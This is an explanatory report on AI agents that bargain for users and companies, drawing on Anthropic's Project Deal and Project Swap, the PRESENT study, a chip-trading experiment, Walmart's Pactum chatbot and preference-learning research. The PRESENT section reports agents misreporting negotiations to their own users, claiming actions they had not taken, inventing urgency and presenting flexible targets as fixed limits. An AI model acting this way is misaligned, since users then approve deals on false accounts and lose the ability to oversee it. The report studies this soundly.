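According to Colliander, the researchers compare AI agents with the people who represent clients in other markets. An American stockbroker, for example, must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A rule about prices could have caught the sale of the bicycle for $38, but only a test of understanding could have caught the duplicate snowboard.

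### Changing the model and changing the instructions

After the trading, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to also look out for everyone getting a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that upgrading an agent from Haiku to the more powerful Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

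A stronger model could get better results by trading better or by inferring more from the same five-minute chat. Its advantage is therefore consistent with the finding that missing information was the main problem.

Project Deal found something similar. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for the difference in asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either.

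The models did follow instructions about style. One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent played that part while haggling over a bicycle. But the tone of the negotiation had little effect on the price. A user who dislikes a deal may respond by telling the agent to be tougher, which would have achieved little in these two markets. A specific correction, such as a higher minimum price or "no more crime novels", gives the agent information it can use to choose different deals.

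Other research has found larger effects of style. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed. Colliander also describes Michelle Vaccaro's study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. In Project Swap, ruthless agents did slightly better, so the best style probably depends on the market.

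### The participants and the company

All participants in the two experiments worked for Anthropic, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. People who work at an AI company may be unusually good at telling a language model what they want, so a five-minute chat with someone outside the industry could be less informative. The participants were also trading with colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents in a world of corporations might face very different incentives.

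The volunteers' enthusiasm is also hard to generalise from. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this, but 17 of the 69 participants did not complete it. Those 17 may have been less interested in the idea.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. Colliander reports that it is preparing for a stock market listing with AI agents at the centre of its strategy. Citing the Financial Times, he also says it has consulted law firms about how agents should represent people in negotiations, and is considering how often an agent should check with its user. Anthropic sells both Haiku and Opus, so it has an obvious reason to welcome evidence that the stronger model gets better deals. But it assigned the models at random in Project Deal and published unfavourable results, including the duplicate snowboard and the users who saw no benefit from the stronger model.

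### No second round

As Anthropic describes them, neither experiment gave an agent its user's reactions and then had it trade again. The four markets in Project Deal ran in parallel from the same interviews, so no agent could apply what it had learned in one market to another. The reruns in Project Swap changed the model or the instructions, so they show the effect of replacing or redirecting an agent, not whether an agent improves with experience.

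Researchers could adapt Project Swap's method to test this. After a first round of trading, half of the agents would receive their users' comments on the books they got, and half would not. All the agents would then rank ten new books, and the researchers would compare these rankings with the users' own. If the comments help, the agents that received them should agree with their users on more pairs of books than the others. This would be a more sensitive test than asking users how satisfied they were, since satisfaction ratings in Project Deal hardly differed between two models whose results were clearly different.

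The books would have to be new, because otherwise an agent could do well just by remembering which titles its user had mentioned. The users would also have to make a new ranking each time, because someone who has just finished a good thriller may want another, or may have had enough of thrillers.

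## Keeping the user in the loop while the agent bargains

The agents in Project Deal worked from one interview and could not check anything with their users. A user who stays in contact can answer questions during the bargaining and refuse a bad deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how this contact changes an agent's results and behaviour in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. In their simulations, agents in contact with a user got better deals, but not because they knew more about what the user wanted. Some also gave the user false reports, which matters for updating the preference model because the user's next answer depends on what the agent has told her.

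### How the experiment works

Pan and colleagues built PRESENT, a framework in which two agents play the same negotiation game with or without a user behind one of them. The user is a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with written preferences. It can take part at three points:

1. Before the bargaining starts, it briefs the agent, which can ask follow-up questions.
2. During the bargaining, the agent can consult it before making a move.
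3. When the agent accepts an offer, the user sees the exact terms and approves or refuses them.

The user can't see the messages between the two agents and relies on its own agent for updates. An agent with a user also has to ask for the user's preferences, while an agent without one starts with the full preferences in its instructions.

In five of the seven games, the payout depends on a single sum of money: the price of a widget, a car or a bicycle, an engineer's hourly rate, or a division of $100. The other two games involve several kinds of items that each side values differently. They are the game of books, hats and balls that Lewis and colleagues used, and CaSiNo, in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. Each of eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families played every game 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200 runs.

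### Steering, not better knowledge

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. (The researchers express payouts as a percentage of the highest average that either side reached in the game.) They also tested two less active users:

| User | What the user does | Change in payout | Runs with false or pressuring messages to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Briefs the agent, answers its questions, approves or refuses the deal | +13.7% | 14.3% |
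| Opening briefing only | Briefs the agent, then leaves everything to it | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Passive | Passes on its written preferences word for word, then leaves everything to the agent | −0.3% (not significant) | 8.6% |

The passive user gives the agent the same information that an agent without a user already has, and the payout doesn't change. In a further test on some of the models and games, agents with both an active user and the full preferences in their instructions increased their payout by 24.2%, compared with 24.0% for agents that had to ask for the preferences. The gain therefore came from steering, meaning the user's instructions on how to bargain, rather than from knowing the preferences.

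Agents with an active user made more aggressive opening offers on average, though not in every game. They also made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, and conceded less each time. An agent could do this without learning anything about its user. The payout in the $100 game rose by 20.8% even when agent and user both ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, so the improvement did not come only from a stronger model's skill.

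The methods that calculate the value of a question count only what the answer reveals about preferences, so they would assign no value to consulting a user whose preferences the agent already has. Yet consulting was clearly useful here. But an agent has to keep tactical advice separate from its user model. If Nadia says "start at $450 and don't rush", she has not said that she would refuse to pay $600, or that price matters more to her than before. In Baarslag and Gerding's formula, her advice should change α, the utility the agent holds out for, and not U, its estimate of what the deal is worth to her.

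The payout figures have two limitations. In the five money games, once the two sides agree, every dollar one side gains comes from the other. The results show that having a user helps an agent against one without a user, but two equally active users could both gain only if they also closed more deals. The payout formulas also leave out some of the users' stated limits. The car seller has an "absolute minimum" of $12,000, but the formula scores a sale at $11,000 as 11,000 and no sale as zero. An agent could therefore increase its payout by making a deal its user had ruled out.

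### No gain when there were several items

The user made no significant difference in the two games with several items (+1.0% in CaSiNo and −0.7% in the game of books, hats and balls). In these games, both sides can gain by trading items they value differently, and tough bargaining doesn't help them find those trades.

In one CaSiNo transcript, a package of food, water or firewood is worth 4, 3 or 5 points respectively to the first camper, and 3, 4 or 5 points to the second. The first camper's agent asks its user about an offer of two food, one water and two firewood. The offer is worth 21 points to the user, far more than the 5 points for no deal, so the user approves. The second camper gets 16 points. If the first camper had swapped the water for the second camper's food, both would have gained a point, for totals of 22 and 17.

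The user had told the agent in the briefing that water was the best thing to concede. But the agent only asked whether to accept the current offer, and the user, who could not see the negotiation, didn't suggest an alternative.

The lack of a gain is also mildly encouraging, because agents that had to learn the items' values from the user did about as well as agents that had no user and knew the exact values. However, the researchers had written down the simulated user's preferences, so it could describe them accurately. In Project Swap, which had real users, Anthropic found that the main problem was missing information about them.

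### Flexible wishes become fixed demands

Agents with a user were also more likely to misrepresent what the user wanted. Pan and colleagues call it preference hardening when an agent presents a flexible preference to the counterparty as a fixed demand. This happened in 17.35% of runs with a user and 2.92% of runs without one.

In one run, the user said its goal was "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned against making up a tighter limit. The agent then told the counterparty that the target was "non-negotiable". The user model's own instructions also forbid it to turn soft targets into strict limits, so the agent probably introduces most of the distortion.

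The researchers don't count preference hardening as misbehaviour, because claiming to have no room to move is a common bargaining tactic. It did little for the agents, though, as its correlation with payout was only 0.08.

The tactic becomes more harmful if the agent later treats its own claim as true. Suppose Nadia hopes to pay about $500 for her washing machine, and the agent tells the seller that $500 is her limit. The seller offers $560 with delivery in two days, which is worth 0.81 to her. The agent can still accept if it has kept track of the bluff, but if it rereads its messages and takes the limit as real, it will walk away, leaving her with an outcome worth 0.2. To avoid this, it should store what Nadia said separately from what it told the seller.

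### False reports and the user's next answer

In 14.3% of runs, the agent misled or pressured its own user at least once. In most of these (13.0% of all runs), it gave a false account of the negotiation or left out an important alternative. Agents also claimed to have done things they had not (3.3%) and invented reasons to hurry (2.5%). One agent said it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit and 36 of the 40 permitted actions remained.

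The rate of misreporting ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misreporting had almost no correlation with payout (0.03), so it doesn't seem to get users better deals. Pan and colleagues don't know why it happens.

Two of their transcripts show how a false report affects the user's decision:

- **The missing ball.** The counterparty offers both hats. The agent tells its user that the offer is both hats and the ball, and the user approves. When the software shows the agent the real terms, the agent blames the discrepancy on the system. The user then sees the terms too and refuses the deal.
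- **The offer never made.** In the $100 game, the user tells the agent to offer $42, and to accept the other side's demand for $43 only if that fails. The agent accepts $43 immediately and tells the user that the other side "held firm". The user approves.

The final check caught the missing ball because the terms were wrong. It could not catch the second error because the $43 price was correct and only the account of how the agent reached it was false.

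An agent that misreports an offer to the user can also corrupt its user model, even if the user answers honestly. Suppose Nadia's agent asks her to choose between a fast deal ($700, in 2 days) and a cheap one ($440, in 9 days), but tells her that the cheap one takes 4 days. At 4 days, the cheap deal would be worth 0.76 to her and the fast one 0.705, so she picks the cheap one. If the agent records this as a preference for the 9-day deal, it will conclude that her price weight is above 0.52, when it is 0.3.

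The agent can avoid this mistake by interpreting her answer using the description she saw. Choosing $440 in 4 days over the fast deal implies only that her price weight is above about 0.24, which is true. An agent should therefore record what it told the user as well as what the counterparty offered.

Some of the methods described earlier treat the user's answers as noisy, but this only partly solves the problem. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, whereas errors in the agent's reports may all bias the answers in the same direction. In each of the examples above, the false report made the user more likely to accept the current offer. An agent that learned from the resulting approvals would come to see its user as easier to satisfy than she is.

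Users would find it hard to avoid false reports over many purchases. If agents misreport in 13% of negotiations and each negotiation is independent, a user has about a 75% chance of receiving at least one false report in ten negotiations. At GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of 1.3%, the chance is about 12%.

Pan and colleagues tried two changes on a subset of models and games. Letting the user read the messages between the agents did not reduce the rate of false or pressuring messages (13.9%, compared with 13.4%). Access to the messages may still have helped users spot errors, since the rate measures what agents say and not whether users believe it. Removing the final approval step cut the rate to 4.3% and hardly affected payouts. An agent that reports less often has fewer chances to misreport, but without the approval step, the user with the missing ball would have been left with an unwanted deal. It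 might be safer for the software to show the user the counterparty's exact offer whenever the agent consults her.

### Simulated users and a model as judge

The simulated users always answer the agent's questions, however many it asks, and their preferences fit on a few lines. Real users may brief an agent less clearly or ignore its questions. The benefit also depends on which model plays the user. In the $100 game, three agent models gained 24.9% on average with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user but only 10.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.

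Simulated users can also be inconsistent. In one transcript, an agent tells its user that a 16-point deal is below the user's "acceptable minimum" of 19, a limit that isn't in the user's written preferences. The user concludes in its private reasoning that 19 is only a soft target and that it should approve the deal, but then refuses it. An agent that updated on this refusal would raise its estimate of the user's walk-away value, although the true value is 5.

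The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge which messages were misleading or hardened a preference. They compared its judgements with one author's labels for 229 turns from 20 runs. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.84 per run for misbehaviour, compared with 0.58 for the next-best judge. It scored 0.94 for preference hardening.

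These are good scores, but the sample is small. If the 20 runs were typical, only about three contained misbehaviour towards the user. The check also doesn't rule out that the judge is more lenient with related models, and the two GPT agents had the lowest rates. The large difference between runs with and without a user is more reliable than the exact percentages or the ranking of models.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

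Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied real people. They had 243 participants trade coloured chips in groups of three. The researchers assigned each player private values for the colours. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of assistant:

- **The adviser** recommends a move, which the player can change.
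- **The coach** comments on a move that the player has drafted.
- **The delegate** makes the move itself, and the player can't veto it.

All three assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose on each turn whether to use the assistant. When asked which they would want in future games, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none.

Only access to the delegate showed signs of raising the group's total gains from trade. Groups in an earlier study without AI achieved 0.537 of the possible maximum. The delegate added 0.084, compared with 0.006 for the adviser and 0.026 for the coach. The p-value for the delegate was 0.033, but it rose to 0.10 once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

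Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, making the trade smaller more often than larger. Only about 30% of those who used the coach changed their offer after hearing its comments.

Edits seem to explain only a small part of the difference between the adviser and the delegate in Zhu and colleagues' data. Accepted trades that began with an AI offer created about the same joint gain with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). Most of the gap came from offers that players made without AI help, which created a joint gain of 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved trading for everyone, but they acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play manually in delegate games.

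The design may also have favoured the delegate. The AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to review the adviser's or coach's suggestions. Players didn't know when others were using AI, and might have been warier of its offers if they had.

Users improved results in PRESENT but not in the chip game, which may be because the experiments used different games, measures and users. PRESENT's gains came from games about dividing a fixed sum, and it measured only one side's payout. The chip game rewards finding trades that benefit both sides, and users didn't help in PRESENT's two games of that kind either. The simulated users encouraged their agents to push harder, whereas people tended to make the AI's offers more cautious.

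An edit that lowers the score may still reveal a real preference. People in the chip game often favoured even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, and Zhu and colleagues note that such offers can build trust. Any resulting loss counted as a mistake in the experiment because the researchers had set the chips' values. If Nadia changed an offer to make it fairer to the seller, her agent should consider that she might value fairness, and ask her.

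An agent that users can't correct gets no such evidence, and the adviser gets only a little. Players made three offers per game, asked for the adviser's help with 55% of them and changed 29% of its suggestions, or about one edit per player every two games. As in the permission studies, the suggestions that players left unchanged are weaker evidence of what they want.

### How often to check back

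Neither experiment establishes how often an agent should consult its user. PRESENT does not account for the user's time. Full involvement raised payouts by 6.7 percentage points over an opening briefing alone, so it would be worthwhile only if the user valued that gain more than the time spent on the extra consultations. It also raised the share of runs with false or pressuring messages from 8.8% to 14.3%. A good briefing may be enough for a cheap purchase.

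Anthropic is weighing the same question. It has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, according to an October 2026 Financial Times report cited by Colliander and by *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Such a document could help prevent preference hardening if it separated strict limits from flexible targets.

Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called a veto window. The agent prepares a move and shows it to the user with an explanation, then carries it out unless she objects within a set time. This requires less effort than approving every step, though she may still feel she has to check everything. The veto window also makes her feedback harder to interpret. A veto shows that something is wrong with the move, but silence could mean she approves or never looked. If the agent treats every silence as approval, it will become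 more confident in its user model as she pays less attention.

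## Company purchasing agents and stakeholders whose aims change

An agent that buys for a company has to satisfy several departments. Finance may want to pay later, while the warehouse wants deliveries on time and the lawyers want an easy way out of the contract. The company's utility function has to combine these wishes, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Walmart, which has automated many of its supplier negotiations, is an example of how a company makes these decisions in practice.

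### Walmart's pilot in Canada

Large companies usually bargain only with their biggest suppliers and offer the rest fixed terms. Walmart hired Pactum, founded in 2019, to negotiate with its smaller suppliers. Pactum's chatbot exchanges offers with a supplier's human representative.

An early pilot in Canada covered suppliers of things Walmart uses but does not sell, such as carts and fleet services. The supply chain association ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of participating suppliers, against a goal of 20%. Agreements took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After the system expanded to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the agreement rate was 68% and the average saving 3%. These suppliers had previously received standard terms, so almost any concession counted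 as a gain.

Suppliers mostly liked the system. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article co-written by a Walmart vice president, cites surveys in which 83% liked being able to make counteroffers and 67% found the chatbot easy to use. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* reports that Pactum gives 83% as the share who found it easy to use, so Pactum may have used another survey or mixed up the two numbers. Another Walmart executive was more guarded and compared suppliers' reactions to shoppers' mixed feelings about self-checkout, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Gizmodo.

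### The position in 2025 and 2026

By 2023, Walmart was also using the chatbot with medium-sized suppliers, and MIT Sloan Management Review put its average savings at 7% to 10%. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe how much freedom Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone give their systems:

| Company | What the AI negotiates | What people still decide |
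|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items | The limits, but not individual deals |
| Maersk | Freight services | Whether to approve the final agreement |
| Vodafone | Maintenance and operations contracts | Critical matters, such as price limits and risks |

MIT Sloan's press release about Vaccaro's negotiation competition, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), says that all three companies use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. Procurement Magazine (July 2026) reported that Walmart uses Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Neither source gives new figures for the results.

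How far Vodafone has gone is less clear. It launched its own procurement platform in 2021, which included contract negotiation. But in September 2025, the procurement company Nomia (2025) announced that Vodafone had chosen it to handle smaller purchases with a mix of AI and human experts. Maersk's enthusiasm for Pactum also warrants some caution, because Maersk helped fund Pactum in 2024, according to the business school IMD. All three companies are probably unusual, since research described in Walton College's *Dean's Report* found that few organisations had adopted AI in procurement.

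### Who sets the objective

Before Pactum's software negotiates for a company, the company has to define a good deal. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, explains that Pactum's negotiation experts ask the company what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which trade-offs it would make between them, and which limits the software must never cross. Pactum's analysts call the result a "value function", according to Chain Store Age.

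At Walmart and Maersk, the company's buyers and the heads of the business units that need the goods define the acceptable trade-offs, such as paying a supplier sooner in return for a discount, or promising 60 days' notice before ending a contract instead of keeping the right to end it at any time. MIT Sloan Management Review does not list finance or legal departments among those who set these trade-offs, although payment dates and termination clauses usually concern them. A company that leaves these departments out may get an objective that the business unit likes but the finance department would reject.

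Some of these trade-offs are easy to compare in money. If a company's annual cost of borrowing is r, paying d days later saves it about r × d/365 of the price. Suppose a supplier offers a 1% discount on a $100,000 contract for payment 30 days sooner. At a borrowing cost of 8%, paying sooner costs the company $658, so the $1,000 discount is worth taking. At 20%, paying sooner costs $1,644, so the company should refuse.

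Contracts are hard to interpret. In the Canadian pilot, Walmart obtained longer payment terms, while some later deals gave suppliers earlier payment. Walmart may have agreed to pay earlier in exchange for a large enough discount, without changing its preference about payment dates.

Other aims are harder to price. In its electronic auctions, Walmart scores each supplier on weighted requirements for cost, quality, service, security and sustainability. The score works like the linear additive utility function, with business unit heads setting the weights. If cost has a low weight, a supplier can't raise its score much by cutting its price. Walmart awards the contract to the winner without further bargaining, so business unit heads have a lot of influence before an auction but can't correct bad weights once they see who has won.

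The vendor has an interest in the objective too. In 2021, Pactum charged customers an annual licence fee plus either a share of the first year's gains or $600 to $6,500 per successful negotiation. Both arrangements reward Pactum for closing deals with measurable savings, but not for a supplier that turns up on time. A company that relies on the vendor's experts to write its objective should check that the objective includes benefits not counted in those savings.

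### What people revise and what the software learns

Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, told Kahn that the system "learns how people negotiate" and improves by trying different tactics. Like the other learning reported, this is about suppliers and bargaining, not what the customer wants. At Walmart and Maersk, the software's experience shortened the setup time for negotiations over new kinds of purchases. Revilla and Saenz say that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier.

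The software can also calculate a target price. Walmart's chatbot takes into account past prices, the cost of materials and estimates of what competitors pay, according to PYMNTS. If steel becomes cheaper, the chatbot may demand a lower price for carts, but the importance of price relative to delivery stays the same.

As far as is publicly known, people at these companies revise the objective, and the software does not revise it by itself. Business unit heads define their needs, buyers turn these into templates or scorecards, and a specialist team at Walmart keeps updating the templates that guide buyers. Pactum's *Capture savings* says that customers set the rules and limits before launch and can set different limits for different business units. Anything outside the limits goes to the customer's staff. The companies could be privately testing software that revises its own objective, but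 reports that software "learns" are not evidence of such tests.

In *Generative AI for Automated Negotiation*, Mohammad, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese technology company NEC suggest that generative AI could refine a company's utility function using feedback from negotiation outcomes, but they don't test this. In their examples, the software instead forecasts demand from sales data and news articles, works out how much the company should buy, and negotiates new deliveries with the supplier.

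In simulations with real petroleum data, this reduced inventory by 24%, compared with 10% when the software used the recent average as its demand forecast. In one case, the software cut the planned quantity from 1,500 units to 1,200. It then assigned a lower utility to a delivery of 1,500 units, although the company still aimed to match supply to demand. A forecast can therefore change the utility of a deal without giving the software authority to change the company's aims.

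### When cash becomes scarce

Suppose a retailer's agent negotiates maintenance contracts for its forklifts. The price is fixed, but the agent can bargain over when the company pays (after 30 to 90 days) and how many visits the contractor guarantees to make on time (90% to 100%). Finance gives the payment term a score from 0 at 30 days to 1 at 90 days. Operations gives punctuality a score from 0 at 90% to 1 at 100%. The company's utility is

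U = g × F + (1 − g) × O

where F is finance's score, O is operations' score and g is the weight on finance. In a normal year, g is 0.3. When cash becomes scarce, the company's management raises it to 0.6.

| | Punctual contractor: 45 days, 99% on time | Patient contractor: 84 days, 93% on time |
|---|---|---|
| Finance's score | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Operations' score | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Utility in a normal year | **0.705** | 0.48 |
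| Utility when cash is scarce | 0.51 | **0.66** |

Neither department has changed its scores, but the company now prefers the patient contractor. The switch happens when g passes 0.48.

The agent's records still favour the punctual contractor. Even if closed deals were good evidence of what a company wants, last year's deals would reflect only last year's weights. If the agent averages over all its deals, and 100 of them reflect a g of 0.3, it would need 150 deals that reflect the new weight to bring its estimate to 0.48. As with Nadia's agent, its estimate would also keep it from making those deals.

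The scores can also mislead people. The best deal now scores 0.66, while last year's scored 0.705, so a manager who looks at the average might conclude that the agent has got worse. The fair comparison is between 0.66 and 0.51, the score last year's deal would get under the new weights.

Contracts signed under the old weights also stay in force after the weights change. If the retailer signed the punctual contractor for a year just before cash ran short, it has to keep paying on 45-day terms. Shorter contracts reduce this problem. In FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*, Rand said that Maersk wanted more short-term agreements because inflation and energy prices had made annual contracts hard to sustain. Pactum's software negotiates with local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship arrives.

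### Feedback from one department

The agent could also change the objective when nobody has decided to. Suppose it is still a normal year, and finance rates the contract with the punctual contractor at 0.25 because the payment term is short. The agent expected 0.705. If the agent treats this rating as the company's opinion, only a g of 1 explains it. With a gain of 0.2, the agent moves g a fifth of the way from 0.3 towards 1, to 0.44. A second such rating from finance moves g to 0.55, and the agent switches to the patient contractor, overruling operations.

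Finance sees every invoice, but operations has little reason to comment while the forklifts work, so it might not object until it is too late. The department that gives more feedback gains more influence over the agent's model of the company's preferences, whether or not the company intended this.

To avoid this, the agent should record who gave each rating and use it to update only that department's scores. It would have predicted finance's rating of 0.25, so it has nothing to correct. If finance had given 0.1, the agent could learn something about how finance values a 45-day term, but not about how much weight to give finance.

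A department can also gain influence by changing its scoring scale. Suppose that after management raises g to 0.6, operations decides that on-time rates of 97% or lower score 0 and rates of 99% or higher score 1. The punctual contractor's utility rises to 0.55 and the patient contractor's falls to 0.54, so the agent switches back to the punctual one. Operations may have a good reason, such as a new warehouse that can't tolerate breakdowns, but the change affects finance as much as a change in g would, so it should need the same approval.

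### Signing off a new objective

Revilla and Saenz point out that when an AI tool makes a mistake, the company is responsible. They recommend clear procedures for review and oversight. A company could apply this to the objective by keeping numbered versions, each listing the weights, scales, hard limits, date and the people who approved it. Finance and operations could both propose changes, but only someone with authority over both could approve a new g.

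If the agent also stores the version number with every offer, the company can rescore old deals fairly and return to an earlier version after a mistake. The record makes it easier to distinguish preference drift from model drift. If the agent's weights have changed but nobody has signed a new version, either the agent has updated them incorrectly or someone has bypassed the procedure.

Approving an objective once is much faster than approving every deal negotiated under it. Pactum's software can run 2,000 negotiations at once for Walmart. A person who spent five minutes checking each result would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

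A delay matters more when negotiations are faster. A two-day sign-off is short compared with the 11 days an agreement took in Walmart's pilot. NEC (2025) reports much faster negotiations in a 2024 trial at one of its group companies, where its software adjusted delivery dates and quantities for about 1,300 parts. The software reached 95% of the agreements without staff, in about 80 seconds instead of hours or days. In two days, an agent that fast could complete more than 2,000 negotiations one after another, all with the old weights. The company could pause the agent until the sign-off, but might then run out of parts.

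A company can avoid most of this delay by approving a rule in advance. Management could agree, for example, that g rises to 0.6 whenever cash reserves fall below a certain level. Or it could approve the formula for the value of late payment and let finance update the borrowing cost daily. The agent then responds immediately, in a way that people have already chosen.

Such a rule is only as reliable as the data it uses. Mohammad and colleagues warn that a generative model could infer a nonexistent trend from news articles, and that the agent would then optimise for it. For the most critical uses, they want people to approve the forecasts and purchasing plans before the agent acts on them.

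The people who approve a new version should also decide whether open offers still stand. A contractor who has spent a week considering a 45-day offer may accept it the day after the weights change. Withdrawing the offer could damage the relationship, but honouring it commits the company to terms it no longer prefers.

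## Adapting when the user's preferences change

When a company's needs change, a manager can approve a new objective and the agent can switch to it immediately. A private user rarely announces that her preferences have changed, and may not have noticed it herself. Her agent has to infer the change from her reactions, although a surprising reaction could also be a one-off.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when users change their minds. These agents fetch things around the house and choose products online rather than bargain, but much of the argument also applies to bargaining agents, because their user models can become outdated too.

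### Asking, acting and storing corrections

Liang and colleagues call their method PAHF, short for Personalized Agents from Human Feedback. A language model keeps short notes about each user, such as "Kate's favourite drink is Coke". It handles each task in three steps:

1. It looks up the notes most relevant to the task. If they don't settle what the user wants, it asks her a question and stores the answer.
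2. It acts on the instruction, the notes and any answer.
3. If the action was wrong, the user says so. If her comment contains a preference, the agent stores it. When a similar note already exists, the language model merges the two and replaces the old text.

In the researchers' example, the agent asks Kate which drink she prefers, and she says Coke. Later it brings her a Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On another day it brings tea, but she has since switched to coffee and corrects it again. The agent filled the first gap in its knowledge by asking a question, but it discovered the two later errors only because Kate reacted to the wrong drink.

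### Why asking only when unsure fails

After a user, Kate, switches to coffee, the agent's notes still clearly list her old drink, so the agent sees no reason to ask and brings the wrong one. Liang and colleagues call this state "confidently wrong".

When a user's preferences change, an agent that ignores corrections can make many more mistakes than one that learns from them. Suppose a user has two options, A and B, and switches from A to B at a random moment during T tasks. Her instructions look the same before and after, so an agent that ignores corrections can't time its own switch to match hers. If it sticks with A, it is wrong on about half the tasks on average. Its best strategy is to switch to B halfway through, which still averages about T/4 mistakes. An agent that learns from its first error makes only one mistake.

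For an agent that uses both questions and corrections, the expected number of mistakes is

O(K + γT·m^(−k))

where

- T is the number of tasks
- K is the maximum number of times the user's preferences change
- γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, meaning that even the best choice based on what the agent knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong
- m is the number of possible answers to each question
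- k is the number of questions the agent may ask before an ambiguous task
- O(…) means that the number of mistakes is at most a constant times the expression in brackets.

The agent makes one mistake each time the user's preferences change, so K changes add K mistakes. In an ambiguous task, each question with m possible answers cuts the chance of error to at most 1/m of what it was. With 100 tasks, two changes, 30% ambiguous tasks and one question with three possible answers per ambiguous task, the expected number of mistakes is at most 2 + 30/3 = 12. A second question reduces this limit to about 5.3, but more questions don't prevent the two mistakes caused by the changes.

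The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that a single correction reveals the right choice. It rules out only agents that wait until they are unsure to ask. An agent that instead asked the user about an old preference before every tenth task would catch each change after four or five wrong tasks on average, even if the user never corrected its mistakes.

### The four-phase test

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on simulated users. In the household tasks, 40 users asked a robot to fetch or put away objects, and the right choice often depended on the user's mood or the time of day. In the shopping tasks, 20 users wanted a product such as a laptop or a dishwasher, and the agent chose one of three options or bought nothing. A product was acceptable only if all its features suited the user. The agent could ask at most one question per task.

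The test had four phases:

1. The agents start with no notes and learn the users' preferences from feedback.
2. They face new tasks without feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agents repeat the tasks from phase 1 with feedback.
4. They face new tasks without feedback, and the researchers score them on the new preferences.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right in phases 2 and 4.

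| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but its table lists them as results from before it.)

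In the household tasks, the questions-only agent fell from 54.1% to 35.7%, so its outdated notes were worse than no notes. It fell even though the new preferences must have been easier to guess, since the agent without memory improved by 12.5 points without having learned anything. The questions-only agent also fell below the agent without memory when the researchers repeated the test with other language models.

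In the shopping tasks, however, the questions-only agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. Liang and colleagues don't explain this. The other two agents with memory improved even more, so something about the second half of the test, such as the extra practice, probably favoured agents with notes. One question per task may also have left enough gaps in the notes that the agent still had reasons to ask.

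The two results are more consistent than they look, because the questions-only agent's gap behind PAHF roughly doubled in both kinds of task after the user's preferences changed. The gap grew from 16.4 to 33.1 points in household tasks and from 6.9 to 14.3 points in shopping.

Most of the adaptation came from corrections. After the user's preferences changed, the corrections-only agent did about as well as PAHF in the household tasks and 3.4 points worse in shopping. Asking first helped mainly at the start, when an agent that didn't ask questions had to learn by making mistakes.

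### What carries over to bargaining

An agent that bargains with outdated issue weights is confidently wrong about what the user wants. If it calculates the value of each question, it asks only when the answer could change its next offer. After many consistent answers, it calculates that asking again has little value, even if the user gave those answers long ago.

Corrections will probably help less in a negotiation. Kate can see that she has the wrong drink and say which one she wants, but Nadia sees only the deal her agent made, not the deals it passed up. In Project Deal, users hardly seemed to notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. Even if Nadia says "I'd have waited longer for a lower price", the agent learns which way to move her weights but not how far. It will therefore probably make more than one mistake each time her preferences change.

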